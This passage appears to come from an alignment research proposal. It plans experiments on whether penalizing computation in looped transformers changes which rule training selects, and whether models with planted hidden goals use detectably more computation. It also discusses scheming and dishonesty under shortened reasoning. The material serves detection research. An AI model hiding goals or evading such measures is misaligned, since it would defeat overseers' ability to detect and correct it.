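Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result for goals. They call a situation distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal does substantially worse at the intended one. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward, where $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing situations in training. So if training can end with any policy within 1% of the best reward, and only 0.5% of situations are distinguishing, it can end with an agent that has the wrong goal.

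Design B should test several shares of distinguishing examples, because the effect of adding them may not be steady. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained networks on two number-sequence rules at once. With 30% of the available data for one rule and none for the other, the network learned the first rule well enough to apply it to new cases. Adding 5% of the data for the other rule made it fail. In a different mixture, plenty of data for one rule helped the network learn the other.

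### Why each training run counts once

Testing one network on 1,000 questions gives a precise estimate of which rule it follows, but that network is only one outcome of training. Another network, trained from different starting weights, might learn the other rule and follow it just as consistently. To estimate how often training produces each rule, researchers have to train many networks and count how many learn each one.

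Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how much training runs can vary. They trained 80 networks per setting to turn English statements into questions, using data that fit both a grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two gave different answers. With three layers, the networks' accuracy clustered around 70%. With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so an average would describe almost none of them.

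If answers from the same run have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ answers from each of $r$ runs are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{rm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. For ten runs, 1,000 questions per run and $\rho=0.9$, this is about 11. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent would make the experiment look about 900 times larger than it is.

A standard calculation gives the number of runs needed. Suppose researchers compare the average scores of two groups and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, each group needs approximately

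$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

runs. For $d=0.5$, this gives 63, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises it to 64.

If each run learns one of two rules and the split is even, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. A change from 50% to 75% in the share of runs that learn a given rule is half a standard deviation, so 64 runs per group are enough to detect it. Smaller changes require many more runs.

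| Share of runs that learn the label rule | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 75% | 55 |
| Rises from 50% to 60% | 385 |
| Rises from 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| Rises from 50% to 51% | 39,237 |

The first three comparisons are practical for very small networks. Li and colleagues trained all their networks in about 25 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so training two groups of 385 similar networks would take about 70 hours. Looped networks that follow eight hops would probably take longer. If the true effect is a one-point change, Design B would take a lot of computing time even with networks this small.

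Researchers could need fewer runs if they paired each penalized network with an unpenalized one that had the same starting weights and the same order of training examples. Li and colleagues found that these two randomly varied factors had about equal influence on which rule a network learned, and that either could change its accuracy on the separating strings by more than 90 percentage points. Pairing would remove both differences at the start of training, though the penalty might soon make the two networks diverge.

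Some runs won't learn either rule. In the parentheses experiment, about 65% of the networks followed neither rule closely enough to appear in either column of the table above. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a pressure toward smaller weights, 18 judged the separating strings by their first symbol. These 18 scored about 55%, which could look like a mixture of counting and nesting. Researchers should therefore compare answers to individual questions and decide in advance what counts as learning a rule.

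### When a penalty makes the network worse

A penalty on loops can change which rule a network learns simply by making it less capable. In *AdaPonderLM* (2026), a looped language model's prediction error rose steadily with the penalty's strength, though only from 2.7425 to 2.7455. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), a network with no penalty answered 56.9% of test problems correctly, while one penalized from the start of training scored 3.8%, though this was a single run. When the researchers introduced the penalty gradually over 20,000 training steps, accuracy was 57.0% and the network used 34% fewer loops.

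The gradual method is a good choice for Design B, but it makes one prediction harder to test. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* passes on a suggestion that extra reasoning might matter more early in training, when a model has less ability to spare. Testing this would require a strong early penalty, which is also the condition most likely to stop the network from learning. The range of usable penalties may also be narrow. *LT2* (2026) reports that small changes in the penalty can move a model from always stopping after one loop to never stopping before the limit.

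A network that can't follow eight hops will learn labels whether or not training favors less computation. Researchers should confirm that penalized networks can learn the hop rule when the labels are random. They should also train a comparison group with no penalty on loops but with another handicap, such as noise in the activations. This handicap should raise the prediction error by the same amount as the penalty does. If the comparison group also shifts to labels, lower capability probably causes the shift.

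Training length matters too. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* reports that networks kept improving on new sentence structures long after their accuracy on familiar ones leveled off. On datasets where earlier studies found accuracy below 20%, longer training raised the average to 80%. A penalty might therefore delay the hop rule without preventing it. Researchers should compare groups both after the same number of training steps and at the same prediction error, and train some networks for much longer.

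### Halting, hidden work and written reasoning

Design B would be cleaner without learned halting, which also changes the computation. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* found that networks can still learn states suited to early exits if training scores the prediction after every loop, with a fixed weight for each loop. In Design B, the two groups would be identical except that one would give more weight to early loops and the other to late loops. Giving early loops more weight would favor answers that are ready early, but it would not reduce the number of operations the network performs.

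Networks may also respond to a penalty by moving computation to other positions. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a looped network with a halting penalty learned to judge whether one node of a graph could be reached from another. It trained on routes of up to five steps, solved six-step routes almost perfectly, and did no better than chance on eight-step routes. The number of loops at the start and end nodes rose only from about 3 for one-step routes to about 4.5 for the longest. According to the paper, other nodes could keep passing information along after these two had stopped. Researchers running Design B should therefore add up loops over all positions and test what happens when every position has to stop at the same time.

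That network did not generalize as far as another looped network that ran a fixed number of steps. This comes close to showing that a halting penalty changes what a network learns, but the two networks also differed in other ways, and failing on long routes is a loss of ability rather than a switch to a competing rule.

The form of the extra computation also matters. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) trained several models on problems with 3 to 6 hops and tested them on problems with 7 to 12. Some models reasoned in vectors, some had pause tokens, and some wrote a chain of thought. Most were highly accurate on the shorter problems, but they differed more on the longer ones, where the models that reasoned in vectors did best and those that wrote a chain of thought did worst. Comparing a looped network with one that has pause tokens would therefore confound the amount of computation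 with its form.

Developers of large models could run a version of Design B by penalizing the length of the chain of thought, but any change in honesty would need careful interpretation. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up, such as losing a raise by crediting a colleague's work. Models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, and generally more so the longer they reasoned. Rewording the question, resampling the answer or adding noise to the activations also reversed dishonest recommendations more often than honest ones.

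If lack of time were what kept these models honest, more reasoning should have made them less honest, but it did not. A length penalty could therefore make a model less honest by shortening its reasoning, without changing its goals. To separate the effect of shorter reasoning from a change in goals, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the penalty at the same reasoning length.

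### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the controls worked and that the pilot study left room for the share of each rule to rise or fall.

| Design | Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Models with hidden goals use more computation than all controls | Keeping these planted goals takes extra computation |
| A | They use no more than models with a harmless condition | The extra computation comes from checking a condition |
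| A | They use no more than ordinary controls | These goals take little extra computation, or the measure misses it |
| B | The penalty makes the label rule more common, but an equal handicap doesn't | Pressure on computation changes which solution training finds |
| B | The penalty and the handicap both make it more common | Lower capability explains the change |
| B | Networks use fewer loops, but the share of each rule stays the same | Networks carry out the same rules more efficiently |
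| B | Neither the loops nor the shares change | The penalty was too weak to test anything |
| B | The penalty makes the hop rule more common | The penalty affects learning in some way other than favoring shallow rules |
| B | Most networks learn neither rule | The penalty or the task needs adjusting |

If Design A gives a positive result but the learned rule does not change in Design B, hidden goals can take extra computation without training selecting against them. Alternatively, pressure on computation could change which rule small networks learn in Design B, while the hidden goals in Design A take so little extra computation that a speed prior would barely select against them.

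A null result would be most informative if the penalty led networks to use fewer loops but did not change how often they learned each rule. The size of the experiment would still limit the conclusion. If half the runs in each group of 64 learned the label rule, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups would extend about 17 percentage points in either direction. With 385 runs per group, it would extend about 7 points, so the experiment could still miss a small but consistent effect.

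The networks from Design B could also help test the measures in Design A. On training examples, a network that follows hops gives the same answers as one that reads labels, but it should use more depth. A measure that can't tell these networks apart is unlikely to detect a hidden goal in a language model. Li and colleagues did something similar with attention patterns and found that networks with attention heads that tracked nesting errors in ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the rules give different answers. Yet disabling the most common type of these heads made networks follow the nesting rule more often, so a part that helps researchers predict which rule a network has learned may not carry out that rule.
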